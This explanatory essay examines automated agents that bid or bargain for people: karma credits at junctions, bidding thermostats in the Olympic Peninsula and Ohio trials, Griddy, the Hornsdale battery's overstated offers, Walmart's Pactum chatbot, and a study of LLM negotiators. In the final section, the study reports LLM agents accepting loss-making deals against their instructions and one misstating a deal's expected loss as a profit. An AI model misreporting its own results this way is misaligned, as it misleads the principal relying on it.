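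Governments already charge for roads, and poorer drivers find tolls harder to pay. In a 2019 case between Austria and Germany, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice wrote that EU law doesn't entitle people to travel free of charge, and that each country may pay for its roads through taxes or tolls. Santos and colleagues rely on this opinion, with the condition that the charge must not discriminate. The Court went on to rule against Germany because its scheme refunded German car owners through a lower vehicle tax.

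Even so, an auctioned junction differs from a toll road in ways that matter to the driver. Express lanes in California run beside free ones, so drivers can avoid paying, but a junction has no free lane. Drivers can usually look up a toll before they set out, and a public authority can limit it. In the auction each winner pays her own bid, so two drivers making the same turn seconds apart may pay very different amounts. When one driver buys a disputed slot, another has to wait, but the money goes to the manager, not the driver who waits.

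Tolls are also more contested than the comparison implies. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) reports that New York resisted congestion charging for almost 73 years. The charge for driving into Manhattan began in January 2025, after protests and lawsuits, at a peak price of $9 instead of the planned $15. Even California's express lanes got the nickname "Lexus lanes".

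### Paying with credits

Santos and colleagues briefly mention another way to share out crossings, by limiting how many reservations a driver can make in a month or a year. A "karma" scheme develops this idea by having drivers spend credits to go first and earn them by giving way, with no buying or selling of credits for money. *CARMA* (2022) points out that tradable credits would again favour travellers with high incomes, so the ban on trading is essential.

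Suppose drivers A and B meet at a junction with 9 credits each. A is late and bids 6, while B is in no hurry and bids 2. A crosses first and pays 6 credits into a pool, which the system divides equally among all drivers. If winners at other junctions also pay 6, the pool holds 6 credits for every two drivers, so each driver receives 3. A now has 6 credits and B has 12. If they meet again when B is late, B is certain to win by bidding 7, because A has only 6.

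*Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) described a version in which the winner gives credits, called karma, directly to the other driver. Cars at a junction rarely meet twice, so karma lets a driver who gives way have the favour returned by a stranger. It also gives drivers a reason to be honest about how urgent their trips are. If they were simply asked, they would all claim to be in a great hurry.

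The simulation had 200 agents that met in random pairs, each with between 0 and 12 credits. At each encounter, an agent had an even chance of being in a hurry. When agents weighted a delay at their next encounter at 85% of a current one, their bidding produced results very close to those of a central controller with exact information about who was in a hurry. When they gave no weight to later delays, they bid all their credits whenever they were in a hurry, and the results were much worse, though still better than choosing the winner at random.

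People are less consistent than simulated agents. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, recruited 400 online workers to play a bidding game in groups of 20. Each player started with 9 credits and met a random opponent in each of 50 rounds. Players saw how many points a win was worth in that round, for example 1 or 5, and had ten seconds to bid. They earned more money if they timed their bids well.

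In 19 of the 20 groups, players scored more in total than they would have under random allocation. The researchers ranked the players by result and compared each tenth with the matching tenth under random allocation. Only the lowest tenth did worse, and it consisted mostly of people who had stopped playing, for whom the system bid zero. The most common mistake was bidding too much in rounds that hardly mattered. In one version of the game, the typical player gained 13% over random allocation, while a separate group of graduate students in game theory gained 37%.

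Both studies examined karma in abstract games, not on roads. The closest real example comes from American food banks, which bid for donated food with "shares" that return to all of them at the end of each day. Elokda and colleagues cite evidence that this system increased participation and helped donations move faster. *Karma Mechanisms for Decentralised, Cooperative Multi Agent Path Finding* (2026) used credits to settle conflicts between the planned paths of pairs of moving agents. The credits spread the burden of changing course more fairly, but the study leaves open whether the winner should pay the other agent or a common pool, and whether balances need limits or regular resets.

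### What karma leaves open

Karma would meet the Spanish lawyers' main demands fairly directly. Nobody needs money to cross, and no crossing can take more credits than a driver is allowed to hold. Rich and poor drivers start with the same number of credits.

Whether this is fair depends on how one compares people's needs. Elokda and colleagues (2025) show that if drivers have equal rights and compete for a single resource, each gets the same share of it in the long run, and bids affect only when they get it. This suits an office worker who is late once a month and can save up for that morning. A midwife who is in a hurry on most of her trips gets no larger share, so she will often be outbid when she is in a hurry.

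The article defends this result by arguing that different people's urgency can't be compared on a common scale, and that rewarding large claims would lead everyone to exaggerate. It instead measures success by the product of everyone's long-run gains, as in Nash's solution for two bargainers, and proves that karma can maximize this product under certain conditions. A city could still give midwives a larger share of the pool, but someone would have to decide who else qualifies.

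If the same credits worked at every junction, a driver who used only quiet junctions might also receive more from the pool than she ever needed to spend. Her balance would keep growing while other drivers had fewer credits to bid with. Limiting balances helps but makes the system harder to analyse.

For a principal, the greater worry is an agent that spends her credits badly. If it wasted money, she could try to recover the sum shown on her statement. Credits have no market price, so it would be hard to say what anyone owes her. She also can't top up her balance on the morning of a flight. An agent that fails and bids zero would harm her less obviously, because her balance would look normal while she waited at every junction.

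Karma therefore removes the advantage of a larger budget but not the advantage of a better agent. Wealthier drivers could still buy software that bids better, unless the city gave everyone the same program. Elokda and colleagues suggest testing a system in which the person decides whether to bid and a bot works out how much. The driver would then only have to judge whether the trip is worth spending credits on, and she has more information about that than the bot does.

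## Household devices that bid for electricity, and two electricity commitments that went wrong

Auctions at junctions have only been simulated, but household devices have bid for power in real homes. An early trial was on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State, where the population was growing and the transmission lines might not have carried enough power on the coldest days. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, wanted to know whether homes and businesses could delay the need for new lines by cutting their use at peak times.

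Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues (2007), in *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects Part I. Olympic Peninsula Project*, describe the year-long trial, which began in April 2006. They had hoped for 200 homes and signed up 112. Five municipal water pumps, a laboratory building and several generators also took part. Only about 28% of the homes, roughly 31, bought power at a price that changed every five minutes. The rest paid a fixed price, paid scheduled peak and off-peak prices, or belonged to a control group.

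### An auction every five minutes

The trial used a double auction, in which buyers submit bids and sellers submit offers. Every five minutes, a central computer ranked the bids from highest to lowest and the offers from lowest to highest. The price where the two lists met became the price for everyone.

The cheapest supply came over the power line, at the regional wholesale price plus a small premium, but the line could carry only a limited amount. When demand exceeded that limit, the price had to rise until enough devices dropped out or starting a local generator became worthwhile. Lights, refrigerators and other appliances outside the project's control entered the auction at $9,999 a megawatt-hour, so in practice they would run at any price.

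Suppose the line can carry 500 kilowatts and uncontrolled appliances are using 480. Three homes each want 10 kilowatts for heating, and their thermostats bid $80, $63 and $55 a megawatt-hour. The remaining 20 kilowatts are enough for two homes. The price settles between $55 and $63, so the first two homes get heat and the third waits. Five minutes later the third home is colder, so its thermostat bids more.

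Both winners pay the same price, unlike winners in the Madrid road auction, so a thermostat has little to gain by bidding low. Every home also had the same bidding program, so no household had a better agent than its neighbours.

A bid in this auction is a weak promise. It helps set the price, but the household doesn't have to buy the power. The household pays the published price for whatever its meter records in those five minutes, and the occupant can press a button on the thermostat to heat the house regardless of the bid.

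### How a comfort setting becomes a bid

Each occupant chose a temperature and then picked a comfort setting from a list that ran from "maximum economy" to "maximum comfort". Each setting stood for two numbers. One was how far the temperature could drift from the occupant's choice, and the other, the comfort factor, was how strongly the bid would rise as it drifted. The project never asked occupants how many dollars a megawatt-hour they would pay to cool a bedroom by one degree, which few people could say.

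For air conditioning, the thermostat calculated its bid like this:

bid = P + (T − T₀) × kσ / (Tₘₐₓ − T₀)

P is the average price over the past 24 hours, and σ is the standard deviation of those prices, a measure of how much they varied. T is the room's current temperature, T₀ is the temperature the occupant chose, Tₘₐₓ is the upper limit, and k is the comfort factor.

Suppose the average price is $50 a megawatt-hour, the standard deviation is $10 and the comfort factor is 2. The occupant has chosen 72°F with an upper limit of 77°F, and the room has warmed to about 75.3°F, two thirds of the way to the limit. The bid is 50 + ⅔ × 2 × 10, or about $63 a megawatt-hour, which is 6.3 cents a kilowatt-hour, the unit used on household bills.

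After the auction, the thermostat uses the price to set a new target temperature. If the price is $60, which is $10 above average, the target rises to 74.5°F. The room is warmer than that, so the air conditioner runs. At $70, the target rises to the 77°F limit and the air conditioner stays off. Heating works in reverse, so a colder room produces a higher bid. Heating was the more common case on the peninsula, where summers are cool and few homes had air conditioning.

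The comfort setting strongly affects the bid. With the same prices, each degree of discomfort adds $1 to the bid under "maximum economy", which has a comfort factor of 1 and lets the temperature drift by 10 degrees. Each degree adds $6 under "maximum comfort", which has a factor of 3 and allows a drift of 5 degrees.

This makes preferences easy to elicit, because the occupant describes her comfort in ordinary words and the program supplies the prices. The program also adjusts when electricity becomes permanently more expensive, so nobody has to change a figure such as 30 cents. But the thermostat only compares the current price with prices over the last 24 hours, so the occupant has no way to tell it that she can't afford more than a certain amount.

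Water heaters needed a different method because they couldn't report their water temperature. When the price was above average, the project switched each one off with a probability that depended on the price and the owner's setting. When the price was one standard deviation above average, a heater on the "balanced" setting had a 34% chance of being off for the next five minutes, and one on "maximum economy" had a 68% chance. At or below the average price, every heater could run.

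A few of the comfort settings let the thermostat heat a home up to 3 degrees above the chosen temperature when power was cheap. Power was cheapest in the middle of the night, and several occupants objected to waking up in an overheated house in winter. The program had followed its mandate, but these occupants hadn't understood what they had authorised. The project advised them to choose a different setting.

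### What the Olympic Peninsula trial found

Households on the five-minute price saved an average of 27% compared with the control group, according to Hammerstrom and colleagues. Those on the peak and off-peak timetable saved 30%, and those on the fixed price saved 2%.

These savings came from accounts that the project funded, and every household kept paying its utility as usual. The project put money into each home's account every month, deducted the cost of the home's electricity at the trial price and paid out what was left each quarter. The account could never go below zero, so a household couldn't lose its own money. The project also adjusted the accounts to keep average payments close to the $150 it had promised, and three of the four groups ended up within a dollar of that figure.

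The savings also depended partly on the prices the project chose. Hammerstrom and colleagues thought the five-minute price should probably have been higher than the fixed price in winter, but it wasn't. Homes on the five-minute price used about as much electricity as the control group, 47 kilowatt-hours a day, while homes on the timetable used 39. The groups were small and consumption varied widely within them, so the trial is better evidence that the bidding worked than of how much a household would save.

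Peak demand fell more when the project limited the line more tightly. It fell by about 5% with a limit of 750 kilowatts and by about 20% with a limit of 500. When the power supplied by local generators is also counted, the average reductions in peak flow over the line were 19% and 30%, respectively. The auction kept the flow within the limit in all but one of more than 100,000 five-minute periods. In that period, demand from appliances outside the project's control exceeded the total supply, and the line carried 20 kilowatts over the limit.

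But the project calculated its results as if the homes, pumps and generators shared one line, when they were in different places and some of the generators existed only in software. It also used the devices' own bids to estimate what demand would have been without the auction. Homes could cut their demand less when the grid needed it most. During a cold week in December, few homes were warm enough to postpone heating, and actual demand stayed close to the estimate. When the project raised the limit that Friday, all the postponed heating came on, and demand ran above its normal level for nearly half a day.

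Very few people used the override. In the final survey, 95% of respondents said they would be likely to join a similar project again, but 55% couldn't remember which kind of price contract they had. Hammerstrom and colleagues took this as a strong endorsement of controls that people can set once and forget. But it also means that over half of respondents couldn't have said whether a program was bidding on their behalf, let alone whether it was bidding well. About two thirds of the thermostat settings on the five-minute contract were the balanced ones that the project had assigned to everyone at the start. Households that never changed the setting may have been happy with it or may have forgotten about it.

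Early in the trial, a fault affected the control of the water heaters, and several households switched that control off. After the project fixed the fault, these households didn't go back to the more economical settings because the money at stake was too small to win back their trust.

The project also tested a device that left the decision to a person. About 50 clothes dryers could beep and show "Pr" on their front panels when the price was high, and anyone who wanted to start a load then had to press the start button a second time. Whirlpool, which made the dryers, found that they beeped too often because the price could cross the threshold many times in quick succession. Its engineer suggested that each high-price alert last a minimum time, perhaps 30 minutes. Asking a person to approve each decision is reasonable for a load of laundry but impractical for heating bids, which are made every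 five minutes.

### Real bills in Ohio

The follow-up trial in Ohio used a tariff that the state's utility regulator had approved, so the results appeared on customers' actual bills. Widergren, Subbarao and colleagues (2014), in *AEP Ohio gridSMART Demonstration Project Real-Time Pricing Demonstration Analysis*, studied 192 homes served by the utility AEP Ohio from June to September 2013. Only their air conditioners took part. The thermostats bid in much the same way, but the Ohio report's formula divides by the whole range between the lower and upper temperature limits. With limits 5 degrees either side of 72°F, this formula would change the $63 bid in the earlier example to about $57.

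These households paid about 5% less than a matched control group on the standard tariff, even though they used about 2% more electricity. They paid an average of 19.2 cents an hour over the summer, compared with 20.2 cents for the control group. On hot afternoons and evenings, when power is most expensive, they paid slightly more, at 34.1 cents an hour compared with 32.8.

Most of the saving came from rewards paid to homes that cut back their electricity use during 96 experiments. In these, the researchers simulated an overloaded local line, which pushed up the auction price for hours at a time. The average household paid $1.99 a month less than under the standard tariff, but would have paid $3.68 more without the rewards. About 40% of households received little or no reward.

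The experiments also exposed a weakness in the bidding formula. If power costs $50 for 22 hours and $900 for two, the 24-hour average is about $121. A later price of $100 is twice the usual price, but the thermostat treats it as below average and lets the air conditioner run. Widergren and colleagues found that for 24 hours after the experiments, the thermostats responded less to ordinary price changes and may have cooled homes too much while power was still expensive.

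The thermostats' limits also applied to temperature, not spending. Once a room passed its upper limit, the air conditioner ran regardless of the price. This is sensible if the occupant is elderly and the day is dangerously hot, but it means the bidding program could not have kept a bill within a budget.

The tariff protected households from high bills. When an experiment raised the auction price above the normal supply price, the utility refunded the difference, because its own costs had not gone up. In a simulation of that summer with 66 of the experiments, the average monthly bill was about $208 before refunds and rewards and $148 after them. Refunds accounted for $57 of the reduction. The average bill on the standard tariff was $155. AEP Ohio also promised that no household would pay more for the year than it would have on the flat rate, according to *Customer Engagement in AEP gridSMART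 Residential Transactive System* (2014). Because the utility had taken on the risk of a higher annual bill, a household could let its thermostat bid without watching the price.

Few households overrode their thermostats, but the share was higher in longer experiments. No more than 5% of households did so in any two-hour experiment, and in a fifth of those experiments nobody did. In the four-hour experiments, the share reached almost 10% in the worst case. Overrides were more common in the afternoon and evening than at other times. An override helps the person who is too hot, but an operator who relies on these homes has to expect to lose some of the promised reduction when the afternoon gets uncomfortable.

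The Ohio trial provides less evidence about bargaining than its design suggests. The participating homes were about a tenth of those on the four local lines, and their air conditioners were too small a part of the load to affect the price. The auction always settled at either the normal supply price or the maximum allowed, so no household's bid decided the price. That was lucky in one respect, because most of the air conditioners drew more power than their bids stated. The installers had taken the figures from a table, and nobody had checked them against the meter.

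Widergren and colleagues simulated participation by more homes and estimated that if 35% of households took part, they could cut demand by about 5% during a three-and-a-half-hour peak on the wider system and by nearly 8% during a two-hour peak on a local line. Later simulations at PNNL kept the double auction and had the local operator take the results into the wholesale market, both a day ahead and in real time.

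### What households sign up to now

Household contracts on sale by 2025 rarely involve an auction between homes. More often, an energy supplier or another company controls a battery or car charger and trades its power together with that of thousands of other devices. The household lets the company choose when to use the device, within a few limits that the household sets.

On Octopus Energy's Intelligent Octopus Go tariff in Britain, a driver enters how full she wants her car's battery and when she needs the car, and the company picks the charging hours. She can override this and charge at once, but she pays the ordinary rate outside the cheap hours. In Tesla's home battery programmes in California, the owner sets a reserve that the company must leave in the battery for power cuts, and can opt out of an event the company calls.

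Amber Electric in Australia goes further and passes wholesale prices straight to its customers. Its software decides when a home battery should charge and when it should sell. The owner can take over the controls, but she can't undo a sale the software has already made, even if it sold the battery's power for 10 cents at five o'clock and the price reached $2 at six.

Some controls have no override. In Germany, network operators can reduce the power of newly installed heat pumps, car chargers and home batteries when a local line is close to overloading. The household keeps at least 4.2 kilowatts for these devices and pays lower network charges in return, but it can't refuse a reduction. The lack of an override is easier to justify here than in a trade, because one household's refusal could cut off its neighbours' power.

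An override also protects the household only from what the device does, which may not be the main risk. If the tariff follows the wholesale price, a family can switch off every automatic function and still owe more than it can pay. On Octopus's Agile tariff, the unit price changes every half hour but cannot exceed £1 a kilowatt-hour. That limit is several times the normal price, but it lets customers work out the worst case before signing up.

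### Griddy: bound to a price that nobody had negotiated

Griddy was a Texas electricity retailer that charged its customers $9.99 a month and passed on the wholesale price of their power. Customers agreed in advance to pay that price, however high it went, and had no negotiating agent to make offers or set a limit for them. The case still shows what a standing commitment can cost when a price has no useful upper limit.

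The arrangement worked well in ordinary weather, when wholesale power often cost a few cents a kilowatt-hour. In February 2021, a severe winter storm froze power stations and gas equipment across Texas, and the grid operator, ERCOT, cut power to millions of homes to prevent a total collapse of the grid. The market's software was producing prices well below the legal maximum. The state's Public Utility Commission decided that prices should reflect the shortage and on 15 February ordered ERCOT to raise them. The price rose to the maximum of $9,000 a megawatt-hour, or $9 a kilowatt-hour, and stayed there for most of the next four days.

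At that price, a home that used 40 kilowatt-hours a day owed $360 a day, and one with electric heating could easily owe more than twice as much. News reports described extreme cases, including customers with bills of several thousand dollars and a man in the Dallas area who owed more than $16,000. The Texas attorney general later put the unpaid bills of about 24,000 Griddy customers at $29.1 million, or about $1,200 each. Many customers had agreed to automatic payment, so the company charged their cards as the debt grew.

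Griddy had urged its customers to switch to another supplier just before prices rose. The advice was honest, but customers' right to leave was not much use when switching took days. Some suppliers had also stopped accepting new customers, and people without power or internet service could hardly compare suppliers.

ERCOT barred Griddy from the market at the end of February after it failed to pay for its power, and moved its customers to other suppliers. The attorney general sued the company for misleading customers about the risks. Griddy filed for bankruptcy in March, and under a settlement with the state it gave up its claim to the $29.1 million that customers had not paid. Customers who had already paid got no automatic refund and had to seek one through the bankruptcy. Griddy owed ERCOT a similar sum, so cancelling the customers' debts moved much of the loss to others in the market.

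The debts were therefore legally binding until a settlement removed them, and the people who had paid promptly fared worst. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the commission's order in 2024, although ERCOT's independent market monitor had argued that the maximum price stayed in force for more than a day longer than it should have.

A bidding thermostat would have helped Griddy's customers less than one might hope. On the first day, the price would have been far above average, and the thermostat would have let the house cool to its lower limit. But after 24 hours at $9,000, the average would also have been $9,000. The Olympic Peninsula formula would then have treated that as the normal price and aimed for the occupant's usual temperature. (Strictly, it would have failed, because it would have had to divide by a standard deviation of zero.)

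A simple spending cap, like those in the signed instructions that some agents now carry, would not have been safe on its own either. A program that stopped buying electricity at $200 would have turned off the heating during a deadly freeze. A ceiling on what the supplier may charge would have prevented the loss by making the supplier responsible for insuring itself against high wholesale prices. AEP Ohio's promise about the annual bill was a limit of this kind.

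Texas banned retailers from selling wholesale-price plans to households. It also lowered the market's maximum price to $5,000 a megawatt-hour. The lower maximum would have done little for Griddy's customers by itself, since a household using 40 kilowatt-hours a day would still have paid $200 a day at that price.

### Hornsdale: offers that the battery could not honour

The Hornsdale Power Reserve in South Australia is a very large battery built by Tesla and owned by the French company Neoen. Among other things, it sells a standby service. Australia's grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz, which drops if a large power station fails. Batteries and other providers must then add power within seconds. The market operator pays them to be ready, whether or not anything fails.

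It is easy to sell standby power that you can't deliver. A meter shows straight away when a company fails to deliver ordinary electricity, but a company that can't deliver standby power may collect payments for months before anyone notices.

On 9 October 2019, a large coal-fired generator at Kogan Creek in Queensland failed, and the Hornsdale battery supplied less power than its operating company had offered. The market operator raised the matter with the Australian Energy Regulator, which took the company to the Federal Court in 2021. The regulator alleged that from July to November 2019, the company had offered and been paid for standby services that the battery could not fully provide. In 2022, the court ordered the company to pay a penalty of A$900,000.

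The cause was a changed setting. A battery of this kind measures the frequency itself, and a setting determines how much power it adds for a given drop. If the setting calls for 100 megawatts when the frequency falls by half a hertz, and someone changes it to require a fall of a whole hertz, a half-hertz fall will bring only 50 megawatts. Any offer based on the old setting is then twice what the battery will deliver, even though the battery works and has plenty of charge. At Hornsdale, the change appears to have come with an update to Tesla's control software in July 2019, and the company corrected the settings in November.

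The market operator's computers select offers every five minutes, and the battery responds automatically to a fall in frequency. The two systems were not connected, so the offers continued after the battery's behaviour had changed. The regulator complained that the battery could not deliver what had been promised, not that software had offered it at bad prices.

Ohio's air conditioners had a milder version of the same problem. Their bids stated the wrong amount of power, but this didn't affect the price. At Hornsdale, the grid operator was counting on the offered power to keep the grid stable, and the regulator said the shortfall had put the system's security at risk. There was no blackout, but others in the market had paid for protection they didn't fully get.

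The company that made the offers was penalized, even though the settings were in its supplier's software. This seems right, because the market operator could not inspect the battery's code each time it accepted an offer, while the company could have tested the battery after every update and could try to recover its loss from Tesla under their contract. The company's bidding agent had a mandate with no limit on quantity. If the bidding system had capped its offers at what the battery delivered in its latest test, and had stopped offering standby power after any settings change until someone repeated the test, the company would have lost a few days' income in July instead of collecting four months of payments for a service it couldn't fully provide.

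## Walmart's automated bargaining with suppliers

Walmart bargains with suppliers through a chatbot from Pactum, a company founded in 2019. When it began using the software, Walmart approved the range of possible deals in advance. This was more careful than the approach of the company behind the Hornsdale battery, which let software make offers with no limit on quantity. According to Fortune (2021), Pactum co-founder Martin Rand got the idea of removing the human from at least one side of a negotiation from a Harvard negotiation course.

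Remko van Hoek and three co-authors gave the first detailed account of Walmart's automated bargaining in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Harvard Business Review, 2022). Two of the four worked for Walmart, so the article is partly the company's description of its own project.

### Why Walmart started with small suppliers

A large company typically spends 80% of its purchasing budget with its major suppliers, who make up 20% of all its suppliers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*. Buyers negotiate with the major suppliers and offer the rest standard terms. If a buyer's time costs $60 an hour and a negotiation takes 20 hours, saving 1.5% on a $50,000 contract brings in $750 but costs $1,200, so buyers don't negotiate it. Using a chatbot makes such contracts worth negotiating.

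Walmart's pilot covered things it uses but doesn't sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services. Mary Lacity, one of the article's authors, says in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Walmart now using AI for some vendor deals* that companies often start with low-risk purchases and small suppliers, then move on to others as they gain confidence.

### What the buyer sets and the supplier sees

Pactum's analysts begin by mapping what they call the "value function", a utility function for contracts, according to Chain Store Age. Walmart's buyers and the managers who need the goods decide which trade-offs to allow. For example, Walmart might pay sooner in return for a discount, or give 60 days' notice before ending a contract instead of keeping the right to end it at any time.

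Suppose a supplier sells Walmart $100,000 of cart repairs a year and borrows at 12%. Getting paid a month sooner saves the supplier $1,000 a year in interest. If Walmart's cost of capital is 6%, paying a month sooner costs Walmart $500 a year. Any discount between 0.5% and 1% for earlier payment therefore leaves both better off.

The chatbot sends the permitted options in writing to a person at the supplier, who can choose one or make a counteroffer. Lacity stressed that the software only generates options the buyer finds acceptable, unlike ChatGPT, whose output is unpredictable. MIT Sloan Management Review calls the outcomes "deterministic", which is slightly too strong, because Walmart knows the range of possible deals in advance but not which one the supplier will choose.

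Walmart vice-president Darren Carithers described the process as setting the requirements and hearing the result at the end, according to Lidovky.cz's *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart*. In the pilot, agreed terms were to go straight into Walmart's business systems. These accounts suggest that a deal was final once the supplier agreed, without a buyer's review. The shipping company Maersk also uses negotiating software, but a human expert approves the final agreement, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025). The terms the software negotiates therefore don't bind Maersk until the expert approves them.

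### The pilot's results

The pilot lasted three months and involved five buyers and staff from Walmart Canada's finance, treasury and legal departments. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) quotes the main results from the Harvard Business Review article. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers it approached, against a target of 20%, and negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated. The number of suppliers is reported as both 89 and 100, so 64% could mean 57 deals or 64.

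Walmart also extended its payment terms to a new average of 35 days. This figure doesn't show how much suppliers gave up, because it includes the time they already had to wait before the change. For the cart repairer in the example, each extra ten days of waiting would cost about $330 a year. In return, suppliers could get better termination conditions or a chance to sell more, and some got earlier payment.

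Later figures for Walmart's savings are higher. Pactum claimed in 2023 that it had closed deals with 68% of the Walmart suppliers it approached and saved Walmart 3% on average, while MIT Sloan Management Review put the average savings at 7% to 10%. By then Walmart was using the software with other suppliers and for other kinds of purchases, so the increase doesn't show that the chatbot had become a better negotiator.

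In follow-up surveys, 67% of suppliers found the system easy to use and 83% liked being able to make counteroffers. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* cited a report that about 75% preferred the chatbot to a human. A promotional interview in Procurement Magazine (2026) put the figure at 80% and said these suppliers considered the outcome fair, but gave no sample size. Many small suppliers had never negotiated with Walmart before, so some may have preferred the chatbot without ever having dealt with a human buyer there.

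### How far the practice has spread

After the pilot, Walmart extended the software to transport rates, some goods for resale, mid-sized suppliers and more countries. By July 2025, Revilla and Saenz were citing Walmart as an example of fully autonomous negotiation, because its software agreed on restocking terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval.

Most evidence about the scale of automated bargaining in 2026 comes from Pactum. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) cites Pactum's website for the claim that Walmart has used Pactum's bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. Pactum also claims more than 50 large customers with $55 billion of spending "under management", though agents may not have negotiated all of it. It says one customer, Honeywell, has run more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations.

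*Technology*, Walmart's overview of its AI agents, covers shopping, stores, product development and the supply chain but doesn't mention bargaining with suppliers. Investors evidently expect Pactum's business to grow. They put $54 million into the company in June 2025, bringing its total funding to more than $100 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pactum raises $54M for its procurement automation platform* (2025).

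The software now also does more of the work before a negotiation. In March 2026, Pactum (2026) announced an agent that checks incoming purchase requests and picks out those worth negotiating. Buyers can then handle the negotiation themselves or leave it to the software.

### Why Walmart could accept binding deals

Walmart can work out the worst deal on its menu before the chatbot contacts any suppliers. If every option is at least as good for Walmart as the existing contract, a poor negotiation may miss a better deal but can't leave the company worse off.

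This protection depends on the menu being right. If Walmart meant to offer suppliers a 0.3% price increase for accepting later payment and someone entered 3%, the mistake would cost $2,700 a year on a $100,000 contract. Pactum says its chatbot can negotiate with 2,000 suppliers at once. If they all accepted, the mistake would cost $5.4 million a year. Pactum's *Capture savings* recommends starting with about 150 negotiations, which would limit the annual loss to $405,000.

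Small contracts also limit the damage, but Pactum's customers now use it for large ones as well. The company says its largest deal was worth $140.5 million, a claim repeated in Startups Magazine's *Pactum secures $54M in Series C funding to scale agentic AI*. A 1% error on that contract would cost $1.4 million, so a final check by a person would cost very little compared with what it might save.

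The supplier's human negotiator mainly protects the supplier, by being able to refuse terms the business can't afford. That person might also knowingly accept a mistake in the supplier's favor. This is less likely when the supplier hopes to keep Walmart's business, which gives it a good reason to point out an obvious error. Walmart can also correct disappointing terms when the contract is up for renewal. Revilla and Saenz hold the company that uses the software responsible for its mistakes.

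### The supplier's objection

A supplier could fairly object that Walmart chooses which deals to offer. In the cart-repair example, any discount between 0.5% and 1% would benefit both sides. If the only option is a 0.9% discount, Walmart gains $400 and the supplier gains $100. The supplier would be right to accept, but Walmart gets four fifths of the gain because it chose the options.

The right to make counteroffers helps a supplier only if Walmart's limits leave room for a better deal. The supplier also has to guess those limits, while Walmart can calculate what each option is worth to it.

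Small suppliers used to get standard terms and had no choice about them. They could turn the chatbot down, and about a third of those approached in the pilot made no deal. This is a good argument against going back to standard contracts, but it doesn't show that suppliers get a reasonable share of the gains.

A supplier could respond with its own agent. Talking Logistics asked in 2023 what would happen when suppliers' chatbots began negotiating with Walmart's, and whether trust between the two sides would suffer.

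### When language models bargain for both sides

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested language models as both buyer and seller. The agents had no menu of options and bargained over how many units a shop would order and the total price, alternating offers for up to ten rounds. The shop resold each unit for $60, and each unit cost the seller $30 to make.

The buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 40 units or about 80, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. If demand is low, the best order is 40 units. Selling all of them would bring in $2,400, but some may go unsold, so the buyer expects about $2,161. The goods cost $1,200 to make, so any payment between $1,200 and $2,161 benefits both sides, and they have $961 to divide. High demand more than doubles this gain, so a buyer who expects it has a reason to pretend demand will be low, to keep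 the seller from asking for more.

Liang and Xu compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, using a 2015 model by Feng, Lai and Lu. In such an equilibrium, each side uses the rules of probability to update its beliefs about the other after every offer, and neither can do better by changing its strategy, given those beliefs.

If the buyer makes the first offer, the offer reveals the level of demand and the two sides agree at once. A low-demand buyer may have to order slightly fewer than 40 units to be believed, because a high-demand buyer would lose too many sales by copying that order. If the seller goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts immediately and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in the second round. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

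The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set of 2,160, each model bargained against a copy of itself. The prompts included the profit formulas and an instruction not to accept a loss. Each round of delay reduced a deal's value by 10% to 60%, depending on the patience assigned to each side. The table groups the models by capability.

| | Reached a deal | Average rounds | Share of possible gain, ignoring delay | Share of possible gain, counting delay | Deals that lost one side money |
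|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | None |
| Flagship models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

Delay alone reduced the possible gain by 21% to 34%, depending on the patience settings. If each round of delay reduces both sides' gains by 10%, the $961 gain shrinks to about $778 by the third round. But Liang and Xu chose these reductions as a stress test. Language models can exchange offers in seconds, so a few extra rounds may cost a real company almost nothing unless a person has to review each offer.

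The loss-making deals are more worrying because they don't depend on any assumption about delay. Nearly all involved GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that don't work through a problem before answering. When GPT-4o-mini represented both sides, 36.2% of deals lost money for one party. In one negotiation, the agent for a low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units and said this left a small profit, but the expected result was a $239 loss. A seller's agent offered 45 units for $900, although they cost $1,350 to make. Agents made losing deals despite instructions not to accept a loss. Agents that shop for consumers have similarly overspent their budgets in tests.

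### What a closing rate misses

The baseline models closed 96.8% of their negotiations. This rate includes any loss-making deals, and it falls when a model sensibly refuses a deal.

The closing rate also doesn't show which side got the better deal. Qwen3-Max made an average profit of $315 when selling to Gemini-3-Pro, while Gemini-3-Pro made $587 when selling to Qwen3-Max. The closing rate was 100% in both cases. Both are flagship models, so a company couldn't have predicted this gap in agent quality from their capability tier alone.

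The patience settings affected the split even more. Across the nine models, buyers got about 71% of the gain when only the buyer was patient, and about 40% when only the seller was. A principal can put any patience figure in her agent's instructions, however much she would really lose by waiting. When the buyer lost little by waiting, five of the nine models got better results on average if the instructions understated the buyer's patience. In these tests, however, the researchers told each agent the other side's figure, which a real supplier would rarely know.

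Liang and Xu could measure all this because they set the costs and demand themselves. Walmart knows what a contract is worth to it, but usually not what it costs the supplier to fulfil, so it can check that a deal improves on the old terms but not what share of the joint gain it has taken.

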